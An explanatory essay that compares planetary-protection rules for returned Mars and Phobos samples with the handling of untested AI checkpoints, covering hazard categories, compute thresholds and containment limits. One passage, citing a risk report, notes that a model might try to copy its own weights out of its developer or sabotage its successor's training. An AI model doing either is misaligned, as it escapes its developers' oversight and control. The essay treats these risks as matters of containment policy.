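# Planetary protection rules for returned samples, and what they offer for handling AI checkpoints of unknown hazard

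## What returned samples and new AI checkpoints have in common

Planetary protection is the set of rules that keep space missions from carrying harmful biological contamination between Earth and other worlds. Most of the rules concern outbound spacecraft, which might carry microbes from Earth to Mars or an icy moon. A smaller number concern the rock, dust and gas that spacecraft bring back. Space agencies had to write these rules before they had any samples, because a laboratory that can contain a dangerous sample takes years to build, and nobody can examine the sample until it is inside.

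Companies that train large AI models face a similar problem. Training produces checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during or after training, and a new checkpoint may have abilities that nobody has measured. Before any test results come in, its developer has to decide who may copy it, who may run it and what it may connect to.

### Contamination in two directions

Forward contamination is the transfer of Earth's organisms or organic material to another world. Back contamination is harm to Earth from material or organisms that a mission brings back. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), the international scientific body that maintains the rules, wants to prevent the first because microbes from Earth could spoil the search for life on Mars, and the second because it considers returned matter a potential hazard to Earth.

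A microbe that travels from Florida to Mars and back inside a sample tube may be mistaken for Martian life. COSPAR (2026) warns in its current policy that such a false positive could keep a sample locked in containment and make the rules for later missions needlessly strict. Engineers baked the sample tubes now aboard NASA's Perseverance rover at high temperature, according to Stanford's *'Planetary quarantine' report reviews risks of alien contamination of Earth*.

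The legal basis for planetary protection is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Under Article IX, states must explore other worlds without harmfully contaminating them, and must also avoid "adverse changes in the environment of the Earth" from extraterrestrial matter, adopting "appropriate measures" where necessary. The article, which ILA American Branch's *Article IX* (2023) reproduces, opens with a wider duty to act with due regard for the interests of other states. It does not define harm or list measures. Under Article VI, a state bears international responsibility for its national space activities even when a private company carries them out, and it must authorise the company's work and keep supervising it. A firm that wanted to bring back Mars rock would therefore need its government's permission, and that government would answer to every other party to the treaty for what the firm did.

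COSPAR's policy supplies the detail that the treaty lacks. Its Panel on Planetary Protection has roughly equal numbers of agency representatives and independent scientists. The panel reviews published research and proposes changes to the policy, which COSPAR's Bureau must validate. The Bureau approved the current version on 7 November 2025. The policy is voluntary and has no legal force, although COSPAR describes the panel as the only international mechanism set up in response to Article IX.

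COSPAR's policy sorts missions into five categories and divides those that bring samples back to Earth into two classes. "Unrestricted Earth return" covers missions to bodies that scientific consensus holds to have no native life, and it puts no conditions on the return leg. "Restricted Earth return" covers all other sample-return missions, including those to Mars. For these, COSPAR prohibits destructive impact on landing and requires containment of the unsterilised samples and any unsterilised hardware that touched the target body. Engineers speak of "breaking the chain of contact", which means that nothing exposed to unsterilised Martian material reaches Earth outside a sealed container.

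### Apollo, Mars, and the record of restricted returns

*Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001) begins its history of the Apollo quarantine in 1962, when the astronomer Carl Sagan warned of a remote possibility that lunar explorers would bring back organisms able to destroy life on Earth. Two years later the National Academy of Sciences held a conference on the question. The participants, quoted in Gizmodo's *How NASA Prevents a Space Plague Outbreak*, saw no rational way to exclude the possibility of life on the Moon. They wanted crews, spacecraft and samples isolated immediately on return, and the astronauts kept in rigid quarantine for at least three weeks. A survey in November 1965 found no suitable American facility, according to a chronology from the National Academies. An Interagency Committee on Back Contamination was formed in January 1966, with members from NASA, the National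 Academy and the federal departments for agriculture, health and the interior. NASA built the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston. The crews of Apollo 11 and 12 in 1969 and Apollo 14 in 1971 went through quarantine, and their missions brought back a total of 98.7 kilograms of rock and soil, by the weights in the Open University's *Introduction to Planetary Protection*. The Apollo 11 crew was confined for 21 days, according to Scientific American. NASA dropped the quarantine for the last three Apollo crews after scientists judged the Moon lifeless.

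Mars is the next case, and the American plan to return samples from it has already collapsed once. Perseverance landed in Jezero Crater in 2021 and has been filling sample tubes since. NASA and the European Space Agency planned to send a lander to collect the tubes, launch them into Martian orbit on a small rocket, and have a European spacecraft carry them to Earth. The price rose to about $11 billion, with the samples arriving in 2040, according to David (2026), in *NASA's New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed*. According to another review, 2035 and about $8 billion were feasible. The White House proposed cancelling the programme in its budget request for fiscal year 2026. Congress put $110 million into a budget line called Mars Future Missions but earmarked nothing specifically for sample return, according to Smith (2026), in *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From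 Mars*. The Planetary Society's *Mars Sample Return, an international project to bring Mars to Earth* reports that the programme office closed as a result of that year's funding.

In November 2026 NASA announced a new study, the Perseverance Sample Retrieval Architecture. A team will start work in January 2027 and should report the following winter. Smith writes that part of its job is to work out whether some of the constraints on the old mission can be dropped. The study will produce a plan and recommendations, not a spacecraft, so the tubes will stay on Mars for many more years.

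China will probably be the first to return samples from Mars. Its Tianwen-3 mission is due to launch around 2028 and return around 2031, and David gives the target as roughly 500 grams of material. Xinhua's *China to build planetary protection lab for Mars sample-return mission* (2026) describes a laboratory planned for Hefei, where staff will unseal and sterilise samples and assess their biological risk. Li Hang, a planning director at the laboratory that will help run the facility, told Xinhua that China will follow COSPAR's policy. The Hefei facility was still at the planning stage in August 2026, about five years before the samples are due to land.

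NASA first attempted restricted returns with Apollo 11 and 12 in 1969 and Apollo 14 in 1971. *Restricted by Whom?* (Pugel, 2017) describes these missions as the agency's first attempts at what is "now known as" restricted Earth return, which it then called planetary quarantine. *Mars Sample Return (MSR) Sample Receiving Facility (SRF) Assessment Study (MSAS)* (Harrington, Mattingly and colleagues, 2022) states that the Mars campaign was the first mission since Apollo 14 to get that classification from NASA's planetary protection office. Other missions have since returned comet dust, asteroid grains, solar wind particles and more lunar soil, some of it on Soviet, Japanese and Chinese spacecraft, but nothing from Mars. The practical experience of containing samples that might hold life is therefore more than fifty years old, and it comes from the Moon, which turned out to be lifeless.

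### How training produces a checkpoint

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which are random before training. The training software runs the model on a batch of text, measures the error in its predictions of what comes next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. It repeats this with new batches an enormous number of times.

The training software periodically saves the current weights to disk in a file called a checkpoint. Engineers originally did this to protect against hardware failure. A big training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months, some of them fail, and without a recent copy the engineers would have to start over. Each checkpoint is also a complete model, so anyone with the file, the code to load it and enough computing power can run it. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes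 up two terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary hard drive.

Developing one model produces many checkpoints beyond the periodic saves. After the main training run, developers train the model further to hold a conversation, refuse certain requests, and write and run code. They try several recipes in parallel, and each produces its own checkpoints. The product the public knows is one or a few of these. Some of the others deliberately lack safeguards. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites the "helpful only" snapshots that Anthropic kept alongside the standard version of its model Claude Mythos Preview during training. Anthropic used one of them in a trial of how much the model could help people with virology.

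A test result directly describes only the checkpoint that was tested. More training changes the weights and may change what the model can do, so a clean result from one month is only indirect evidence about a checkpoint saved the next. The evidence becomes less direct as more training happens in between.

### Why a checkpoint matters before release

Developers usually start using a model well before they release it. According to Delaney and colleagues, an early version of Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. The outside evaluator METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its launch, and the internal period may have been longer.

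Theft is the most obvious danger in that interval. Anyone who copies the weights permanently removes the model from its developer's control and can then train away its safeguards. Delaney and colleagues doubt that an outsider would find an internal model any easier to steal than a public one, and they worry more about employees or contractors who already have access. The newest internal model is also a more valuable target, since it is typically the most capable one the company has.

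Internal use brings a different exposure. Staff use the new model to review code, monitor security and do research, often giving it access to the training infrastructure, the company's code and the stored weights of other models. Outsiders see little of this. *System cards*, which companies publish with a release, can cover the internal work that went into the released model. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that reports tied to releases may miss everything else, such as ongoing research or tests of other models. A checkpoint that is never released could do months of work without appearing in any public document.

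A model on its own only produces text. Once developers connect it to software that acts on the text by executing commands, editing files or browsing the web, a mistaken or hostile output has effects outside the conversation. The misbehaviour that Delaney and colleagues want companies to plan for includes a model trying to copy its own weights outside the company or sabotage the training of its successor. Both require that somebody has given the model tools to act with.

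### A decision that comes before its evidence

People must decide how to handle a returned sample or a new AI checkpoint before there is evidence to justify the decision, and the only way to get that evidence is to handle the sample or checkpoint.

Planning for Mars samples starts years before anyone can test whether they are hazardous. In 2022, Harrington and colleagues were comparing designs for a facility to receive samples they expected in the early 2030s. The chosen design would have to isolate the samples at the equivalent of biosafety level 4, the strictest class of biological laboratory, until someone had declared them safe or sterilised them. The biohazard assessment that could show this containment to be unnecessary would take place inside the finished building.

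For a checkpoint the gap may last hours, but the order of events is the same. The file is saved to a cluster where some people and programs already have permission to read it. To evaluate it, staff have to load and run it, and to test whether it can break into a computer, they have to give it one to work with. Somebody chose the limits for that session without knowing the result. Putting off the choice does not help much, because an untested file on a shared disk is already under some handling rule, if only the default one.

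When an object proves harmless, a careless procedure looks the same as a careful one, so good luck can be mistaken for good judgement. A negative test result also does not by itself establish that an object is safe, because it shows only that these tests found nothing in this portion of the sample. The 1964 conference made this point in a line quoted by Gizmodo: "Negative data will not prove that extraterrestrial life does not exist".

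A laboratory that receives yellow fever virus can look up the precautions, and Freethink's *How NASA is planning to prevent a Martian plague* lists that virus at biosafety level 3. The classification rests on long experience of how the virus spreads and what it does to people. A Mars sample has no such history. Freethink reports that the planning group Tiger Team RAMA recommended level 4 for it because any Martian pathogen would be completely unfamiliar. Scott Hubbard of Stanford thinks the chance that old Martian rock holds anything infectious is extremely low, but he also says that handlers will treat it like Ebola "until proven safe". The high level is a response to ignorance and the size of the possible loss, not a prediction that the rock is dangerous.

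The nearest AI counterpart to the yellow fever vial is a model that has been public for a year and that outside testers and millions of users have tried. A new checkpoint of its successor is closer to the Mars rock, but developers can make a fair guess about it from earlier checkpoints in the same run and earlier models with similar recipes, whereas the scientists of 1964 had no earlier Moon rock to go by.

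### Who has made the comparison before

At least a few published sources make related comparisons. The closest comes from Dagomar Degroot, an environmental historian at Georgetown University who studied the archives of the Apollo quarantine and found that its containment had failed repeatedly. In *Cosmic Luck*, a Deccan Herald news report on that research, Degroot describes a habit of playing down unlikely catastrophes in favour of likelier, smaller problems, and names artificial intelligence, climate change and nuclear weapons as fields that share it. This passing remark is about what institutions prefer not to think about, and does not address how anyone should store or test a model.

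*On Controllability of AI* (2020) borrows a related case from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Some researchers in that field considered how to handle an alien message that might carry something malicious. They concluded that no quarantine could contain every threat, so a cautious recipient would destroy a complex message after receiving it. In one respect, a message is more like a checkpoint than Mars rock is, because both are information that anyone can copy, and any harm comes from reading or running it. But a message has a sender who may have designed it to escape, while hostile design is only one of several possibilities for a checkpoint. The developer also paid for the checkpoint in order to use it, and so is unlikely to destroy it unread.

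RAND, the American policy research organisation, also did not include planetary protection when it examined historical examples of technology governance for lessons about AI. It chose nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Neither Degroot's remark nor the alien message compares an untested checkpoint with an unopened sample step by step, so a comparison that detailed has to be justified on its own merits.

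## Assigning a hazard category before the object can be examined

A mission needs its hazard category before it has a sample, so COSPAR bases the category on what scientists already know about the destination. Planetary protection has written rules for doing this and a few worked cases. AI developers have comparable background knowledge about a new checkpoint, but so far only scattered rules for using that knowledge, most of them legal thresholds on computing power.

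### The five categories

COSPAR assigns a mission's category according to the body the spacecraft will visit and what the spacecraft will do there. Category I covers all missions to bodies that have no direct bearing on research into the origin of life, such as Jupiter's moon Io. Category II covers missions to bodies that matter to that research but where Earth's microbes have only a remote chance of compromising it, such as Venus, the Moon and comets. Where the chance is significant, as at Mars, an orbiter falls into Category III and a lander into Category IV. The higher categories require more paperwork, cleaner assembly rooms and, for some landers, partial sterilisation of the hardware.

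Category V covers returns to Earth and applies in addition to a mission's outbound category. COSPAR groups the Moon with Earth here because it wants people to be able to travel freely between them, so rock from elsewhere must not contaminate either one.

For a restricted return, the outbound spacecraft must also be clean enough that its own microbes will not interfere with later tests, and the project must accept continuing monitoring. On Earth, scientists must analyse the unsterilised material promptly and under strict containment. Nobody may distribute any of it until it has passed life-detection and biohazard tests or been sterilised by a proven process.

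New data might also move a mission from the unrestricted to the restricted category after launch, when engineers can no longer add a containment system. If they cannot assure a safe return, COSPAR wants them to abandon the sample, and to keep the spacecraft away from Earth and the Moon if the sample is already on board.

### Six questions for small bodies and icy worlds

For some destinations COSPAR simply lists the answer. Mars is restricted, while Venus, Mercury and (these days) the Moon are unrestricted. Asteroids, comets, small moons and icy worlds vary too much for a list, so the mission team has to answer six questions about the body it wants to sample:

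1. Was there never any liquid water in or on it?
2. Were energy sources that life could use never present?
3. Was there never enough organic matter, or carbon dioxide or carbonates with suitable chemical partners, to support life?
4. Since any liquid water disappeared, has the body been through extreme heat, above about 160°C?
5. Has it received enough radiation to sterilise life of the kind found on Earth?
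6. Does equivalent material already reach Earth naturally, for example in meteorites?

A "yes" must be supported by the preponderance of scientific evidence. Containment is necessary only if all six answers are "no" or "uncertain", so a single "yes" exempts the mission even if the other five answers are uncertain.

This makes sense because life as we know it needs water, energy and organic matter together, so the lasting absence of any one of them is enough to rule it out. Heat or radiation would have killed any life that did arise. The question about natural influx is different, because a "yes" means that Earth has already been exposed to such material, not that the material is lifeless.

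The questions come from the National Research Council's *Evaluating the Biological Potential in Samples Returned from Planetary Satellites* (1998). The council's task group found no compromise between strict containment and no special containment. Where data were thin, as for the P-type and D-type asteroids, it leaned towards containment. It also thought the danger was very small, because a microbe that evolved without hosts is unlikely to be good at infecting them. But some microbes on Earth do infect hosts they never evolved with, so the group would not call the risk zero.

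COSPAR's standard of proof is "preponderance of the evidence", which in ordinary legal use means more likely than not. COSPAR attaches no number to the phrase, but the teams that do the calculations tend to use a limit of one in a million. A mission could in principle meet the verbal standard and miss the numerical one by a very wide margin.

COSPAR's 2026 revision extended the guidance on sample return to icy worlds such as Europa and Enceladus. It also shifted the burden of proof for outbound missions to these worlds onto the mission team. These missions now get the stricter Category III or IV by default. To qualify for Category II, the team must show a probability below one in 10,000 that any part of the spacecraft will reach an environment warmer than −28°C within 1,000 years. No known Earth organism can replicate below that temperature.

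### Mars by listing, Phobos by calculation

Mars is already listed, so nobody has to work through the six questions for it. The reasoning behind the listing goes back to a 1997 report on Mars samples, which the National Research Council summarised a year later. According to that report, a returned sample is unlikely to contain a living organism, but nobody can rule it out, so handlers should treat the material as hazardous until they have evidence that it is not.

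Phobos, the larger of Mars's two moons, is a harder case because asteroid impacts on Mars throw rock into space, and some of it lands there. If Mars has microbes, the dust of Phobos may contain a few. The question became practical with Japan's Martian Moons eXploration mission (MMX), which lifted off on 20 October 2026, according to ESA's *MMX lifts off to Mars’s moon Phobos* (2026). The plan on JAXA's *MMX* site is to bring back 10 grams of Phobos in 2031.

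NASA and the European Space Agency asked for advice on the category in 2016, ten years before the launch. The joint committee that answered them published its findings as the National Academies' *Planetary Protection Classification of Sample Return Missions from the Martian Moons* (2019). It had two studies to work from, one by a team called SterLim that ESA sponsored and one by the Japanese space agency, JAXA. Both followed a microbe along the same route. In outline, the expected number of live microbes in a sample is

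N = n × m × s₁ × s₂ × s₃

where n is the number of microbes per kilogram of Martian soil, m is the mass of Martian material in the sample, and the three s terms are the fractions that survive the launch from Mars, the crash into Phobos and the radiation there.

Nobody knows n, so both teams borrowed a figure from the soil of the Atacama Desert, which the committee thought suitably cautious. Many of their other estimates differed. SterLim estimated that 1.6 million kilograms of Martian material had reached Phobos, and JAXA estimated 50 million, a thirtyfold gap that the committee could not explain. SterLim assumed that every microbe survived the launch, while JAXA allowed for some sterilisation. For the crash into Phobos, SterLim put survival at about one microbe in ten at speeds under 2 kilometres per second, and JAXA put it at one in 10,000. The committee found the impact experiments too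 limited to extrapolate from confidently.

SterLim first recommended an unrestricted return, then switched to restricted. An undetected large, young crater on Mars might have thrown fresher material onto Phobos, and the team wanted more than 99.9999% confidence that no such crater existed. The committee thought it highly unlikely that one had been overlooked. JAXA's team said it could not tell whether the chance of picking up a live microbe was above or below one in a million.

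So the direct calculation did not settle the matter. What did most of the work was a comparison with meteorites, which JAXA proposed and the committee redid for a 100-gram sample:

- An impact about a million years ago dug the Martian crater Zunil and threw some 2 × 10¹⁰ kilograms of rock into space. About 0.5% of that, or 10⁸ kilograms, has since fallen on Earth.
- Phobos dust contains at most about 100 parts per million of Martian material from that impact, so 100 grams would hold 10⁻⁵ kilograms, which is ten milligrams. The mission would therefore deliver 10⁻¹³ of what nature has delivered already.
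- On Phobos about one microbe in 10⁴ survives the crash and one in 10⁴ of those survives the radiation, which leaves 10⁻⁸. Of the microbes heading for Earth, about one in 100 arrives soon enough to escape the radiation and at least one in ten of those survives entry, which leaves 10⁻³. That lowers the ratio by another factor of 10⁵.

Multiplying these factors together, the committee found that the sample would carry about 10⁻¹⁸ times as many live microbes as Martian meteorites have brought to Earth. With a much harsher assumption about radiation on the way to Earth, the ratio was still only 10⁻¹². The committee could be confident about the ratio despite doubting many of the inputs because the unknown n appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. It recommended unrestricted return for samples from either moon, which amounts to answering "yes" to COSPAR's question about natural influx.

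JAXA's team then published its work in two parts, both titled *Assessment of the probability of microbial contamination for sample return*. Fujita, Kurosawa and colleagues (2019) cover how microbes leave Mars, and Kurosawa, Genda and colleagues (2019) cover what happens to them on the moons. A later review, *Mars* (2021), draws a firmer conclusion from these papers than the team had given the committee. It reports that the probability stays within the one-in-a-million limit if the sample weighs less than 100 grams (MMX plans to collect 10) and comes from within several tens of centimetres of the surface.

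### Why meteorites do not exempt Mars itself

By the committee's figures, roughly 100 kilograms of Martian material falls on Earth every year, while China's Tianwen-3 mission aims to return half a kilogram. If ten grams of Phobos can go straight to an ordinary laboratory because Martian meteorites already reach Earth, it is fair to ask why half a kilogram of Mars cannot.

In the National Academies' *Goals of and Rationales for Planetary Protection Policies*, another committee conceded that natural exchange between planets makes an absolute quarantine of Earth impossible. But it held that already having pieces of Mars on Earth does not remove the need for prudence with samples. The Phobos committee gave the reasons for that prudence when it ruled that its recommendation does not apply to missions to Mars.

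Martian meteorites may not be equivalent to the samples a mission would return. A meteorite has been through an impact violent enough to throw it off the planet, and only strong rock survives that. Every Martian meteorite in the collections is igneous, although rovers have found plenty of sedimentary rock on Mars. A sampling mission targets places that might preserve traces of life, including sediments and old hot springs, and its drill handles the material gently. Microbes living in damp ground or recent ice might never have survived the trip to Earth in a meteorite, in which case Earth has not been exposed to them.

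These replies only partly defeat the argument. Some Martian meteorites show only weak shock, and some rock from an impact arrives within months, too soon for radiation to sterilise it. So if Mars has ever had much life near its surface, some has probably reached Earth alive. But the comparison with meteorites shows how much exposure a mission would add only for the kinds of rock that reach Earth naturally. The argument is close to decisive for Phobos, where the Martian grains went through the same violent launch as the meteorites, but weak for a core of mudstone from an ancient lake.

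### What a developer knows before the first test

A checkpoint also has a known origin. Before anyone tests it, its developer knows how much computing power went into it, what data it was trained on, which methods produced it and how its predecessors scored. The developer can also forecast some of the checkpoint's properties from smaller training runs.

Computing power is the easiest of these to work out in advance. A common approximation for a conventional model is

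C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data, and C is the number of arithmetic operations. A model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Its developer knows this figure before buying the chips.

Some laws categorize AI models by the number of operations used to train them, which can be estimated before a model is examined. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed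 in September 2025, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. An American executive order of 2023 also used 10²⁶, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Like COSPAR's treatment of icy worlds, the European rule assigns a strict category by default but lets the developer argue that its model doesn't belong there. The consequences differ, however. Developers of models above the European threshold must evaluate them, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, but neither the European nor the Californian statute sets a particular level of containment for an untested checkpoint.

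A compute threshold also becomes less reliable over time, unlike an asteroid's temperature record. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so if a threshold separates dangerous from harmless models this year, some dangerous models will later fall below it.

### How well the training record predicts ability

The measure that developers forecast best is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the main training run, and the loss is the model's average surprise at each token of text it has not seen:

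L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers share this measure (perplexity is the same quantity on another scale) and build common safety standards on it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Pachocki's counterpart at Anthropic, describes the proposal as a set of limits that a company would not cross until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a stated milestone. Such limits are close to a hazard category assigned in advance.

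Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss does not reflect what the model learns in the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and the training software reinforces what worked. Models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things, in this stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Anyone assigning hazard categories by loss alone would have put GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in the same category.

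A new training method can also raise some abilities and leave others unchanged. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a general speed-up to the months when developers were turning to more reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. One of its four metrics, from a benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their training at that kind of task. If so, knowing what a developer trained a model to do would help predict its hazards.

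Even the loss has not fallen at a steady rate. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. A six-month forecast based on the earlier trend would have been a drop of 0.011, but the later rate gives a drop of about 0.078.

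In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) replied that the bend has ordinary causes, which were mostly public. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to have proved it. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord thinks the bend may instead be an artefact of measurement, and notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. If gw is right, OpenAI's staff could have seen the jump coming, while outsiders who trusted the trend could not. That is a reason to have someone with access to the training plans assign the category, although the people with that access also have the most to gain from a lenient one.

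Forecasts of ability, as opposed to loss, have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts for the end of 2026, which assumed existing trends would continue, were also too low.

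At least one detailed forecast missed in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, which had AI advancing very fast, and found that actual progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. A later update raised that to about 75%. So it was possible to overestimate progress, but doing so took a forecast well outside the usual range.

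These forecasters were making predictions about a whole field many months ahead. A developer assigning a category to one checkpoint should have an easier task, because the developer already knows the checkpoint's loss and needs to predict only a few weeks ahead. The predecessor's test results help too, though they are a less reliable baseline than they used to be. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

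The record supports COSPAR's practice of treating "uncertain" as "no". It also suggests that developers could apply the in-flight rule to training runs. A developer can track the loss throughout a run, so it could record a forecast beforehand and move the checkpoints to stricter handling if the loss falls well below that forecast. The developer could also pause the run while engineers improve the containment, which isn't possible with a spacecraft on its way home.

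### A question list for checkpoints

The list below is an illustration based on COSPAR's model, and no developer or regulator has adopted it. Each question concerns one dangerous ability at a time, such as breaking into computer networks. As with asteroids, a "yes" needs good evidence.

| Question | Light fine-tune of a tested model | Developer's largest new run |
|---|---|---|
| Did training use too little computing power to produce the ability? | No | No |
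| Did the training data lack what the ability depends on? | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Did training leave out the methods that build the ability, such as reinforcement learning? | No | No |
| Is the change since the last tested checkpoint too small to have added the ability? | Yes | No |
| Can anyone already download a model that is at least as capable? | Uncertain | No |

If a developer thoroughly tests a large model, finds that it lacks the ability, and then trains it for a few hours on customer-service conversations, the fourth answer exempts the resulting model, which seems right. The developer's largest new run gets no "yes" to any of the questions, so it starts out restricted. Its next largest run probably will too, because a developer's biggest run nearly always goes beyond what it has tested. The questions therefore add little for such runs, and a developer could simply list them as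 restricted, as COSPAR does with Mars.

The exemption for the fine-tune has two conditions. First, the earlier tests must have measured what the model could do with its refusals removed. A few hours of training are unlikely to teach a model much virology, but they can stop it from refusing questions about virology. Second, the fine-tune must be compared with the last *tested* checkpoint, because twenty small changes may add up to a large one even if each is harmless compared with the one before. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. That threshold would exempt far too many modified models if it were used as a test of hazard, though it may be a sensible way to divide legal responsibility.

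Copying COSPAR has a deeper problem, which affects the first three questions. One missing ingredient rules out life because life needs all of them, but the ingredients of a model's abilities can partly replace one another. GPT-4o and o3 came out 22 points apart with the same pretraining loss, because reinforcement learning supplied what better pretraining might have supplied instead. A model with no reinforcement learning could still be dangerous if its pretraining was good enough, and one with modest pretraining could be dangerous after a lot of reinforcement learning. A developer should therefore need a "yes" to all three questions to exempt a checkpoint, and even then the evidence would be weaker than a geologist's evidence that an asteroid never had water.

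### When equivalent models are already public

The last question in the table is the counterpart of the meteorite question. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, theft of the new checkpoint adds little risk. This argument is sound for a small company whose model is well behind the best downloadable ones. What a thief could do with that model gives the company little reason to guard it like a Mars sample.

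As with meteorites, it is hard to show that the two things being compared, here a checkpoint and a public model, are equivalent. The Phobos committee could compare masses and survival rates without knowing anything about Martian life, because the same unknown applied to both sides of the comparison. Two AI models with the same training compute or the same loss may differ greatly in ability, so comparing them on those measures doesn't remove the unknown. Someone has to test a checkpoint to show that it is no more capable than a public model, and once tested, it no longer needs a category for untested objects.

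A model that the public can use only through the developer's website is a poor stand-in for a copy of the weights, because the company can filter its answers, watch for abuse and withdraw it. It is like a meteorite that was partly sterilised on its trip through space, while a stolen copy of the weights is like a fresh core sample. Only models whose weights anyone can download are a fair comparison, and those have been in circulation for a few years at most, compared with the billions of years that meteorites have been falling to Earth.

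The argument also covers only what happens if the checkpoint gets out. Developers often connect a new model to internal systems that an outsider's downloaded copy cannot reach. An equally capable public model makes theft of the new one matter less, but connecting the new one to those systems before testing it is no safer.

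## Deciding how small the chance of escape must be

A mission in the restricted category must contain its samples, but no container is perfect, so somebody has to decide what chance of failure is acceptable. COSPAR's 2026 policy gives no figure and leaves that decision to the space agencies. The European Space Agency (ESA) requires the chance of releasing a single unsterilised Martian particle to be no more than one in a million.

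### Sagan and Coleman's calculation

The practice of setting such limits began with spacecraft going the other way. In the early 1960s Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman worked out how clean a Mars lander had to be. They wanted scientists to finish a long programme of experiments before microbes from Earth contaminated the planet, and they set the desired chance of success at 99.9%. American Scientist's *Infecting Other Worlds* (2001) calls that figure arbitrary. The rest is arithmetic. For small risks, their formula comes down to

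p = L × σ × g + n × i

where p is the tolerated chance of contaminating Mars, L is the number of landers that reach the surface, σ is the chance that a lander leaves a live microbe there, and g is the chance that the microbe survives, grows and spreads. The last term covers accidents: n is the number of orbiters and flybys, and i is the chance that one of them hits Mars.

*A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, which grew out of comments to a NASA subcommittee in December 1965, lists the inputs. Sagan and Coleman wanted 1,200 successful experiments. They assumed 20 experiments per lander, of which about one in ten would work and suit the conditions, and they expected nine landers in ten to function after landing. That takes 1,200 / (20 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 667 landers. They gave landers half of the one-in-1,000 risk and put g at one in 100, so 0.0005 = 667 × σ × 0.01,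 and σ comes to about 7.5 × 10⁻⁵. (Their published figure was 2 × 10⁻⁴, which the critique corrects.)

A COSPAR study group that met in Florence in May 1964 used the same formula and settled on one in 10,000. Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967) recall in *Contamination of Mars* that each member present gave a best estimate for every input, and that the group then reached a final value through discussion.

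The critique calculated that this value implied about 555 lander launches in roughly a decade. Thirty would have been more realistic, and would have allowed a limit of about two in 1,000, twenty times looser, for the same overall risk. *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars*, by Steg and Cornell, gives COSPAR's limit as one in 1,000. It counted failures to collect data as a loss alongside contamination, and also suggested that the requirements might be too strict.

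The one-in-10,000 figure nevertheless remained in use after the programme it was meant for. In 2000 a National Research Council committee recommended it for missions to Europa, and a later Council report traces it to the 1964 resolution. But according to American Scientist, several members of the 2000 committee, including its chair, said that the number was a compromise between their own subjective judgments and that they had added the reference to COSPAR afterwards.

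### One particle in a million

NASA set the limit for returned samples in 1999, in a letter on a planned Mars mission. It required the chance of releasing a particle 0.2 micrometres (0.0002 millimetres) across or larger to be below one in a million. The size came from a workshop that estimated the smallest free-living cell to be about 0.25 micrometres across.

In 2011 ESA asked for a review of both numbers, which led to the European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012). By then microbiologists had found free-living microbes only 0.12 micrometres wide. The foundation's study group also decided to count viruses and gene transfer agents, which are virus-like particles that carry genes from one microbe to another. The smallest known gene transfer agent measured 0.03 micrometres and the smallest known virus 0.017. The group therefore lowered the size to 0.01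 micrometres, below all of them.

The group allowed engineers who could not meet that size to plan for the release of a single particle of up to 0.05 micrometres, provided they showed that nothing smaller was achievable at reasonable cost and independent experts agreed. Such a particle might hold a virus but probably not a free-living microbe. The group allowed no exception for anything larger.

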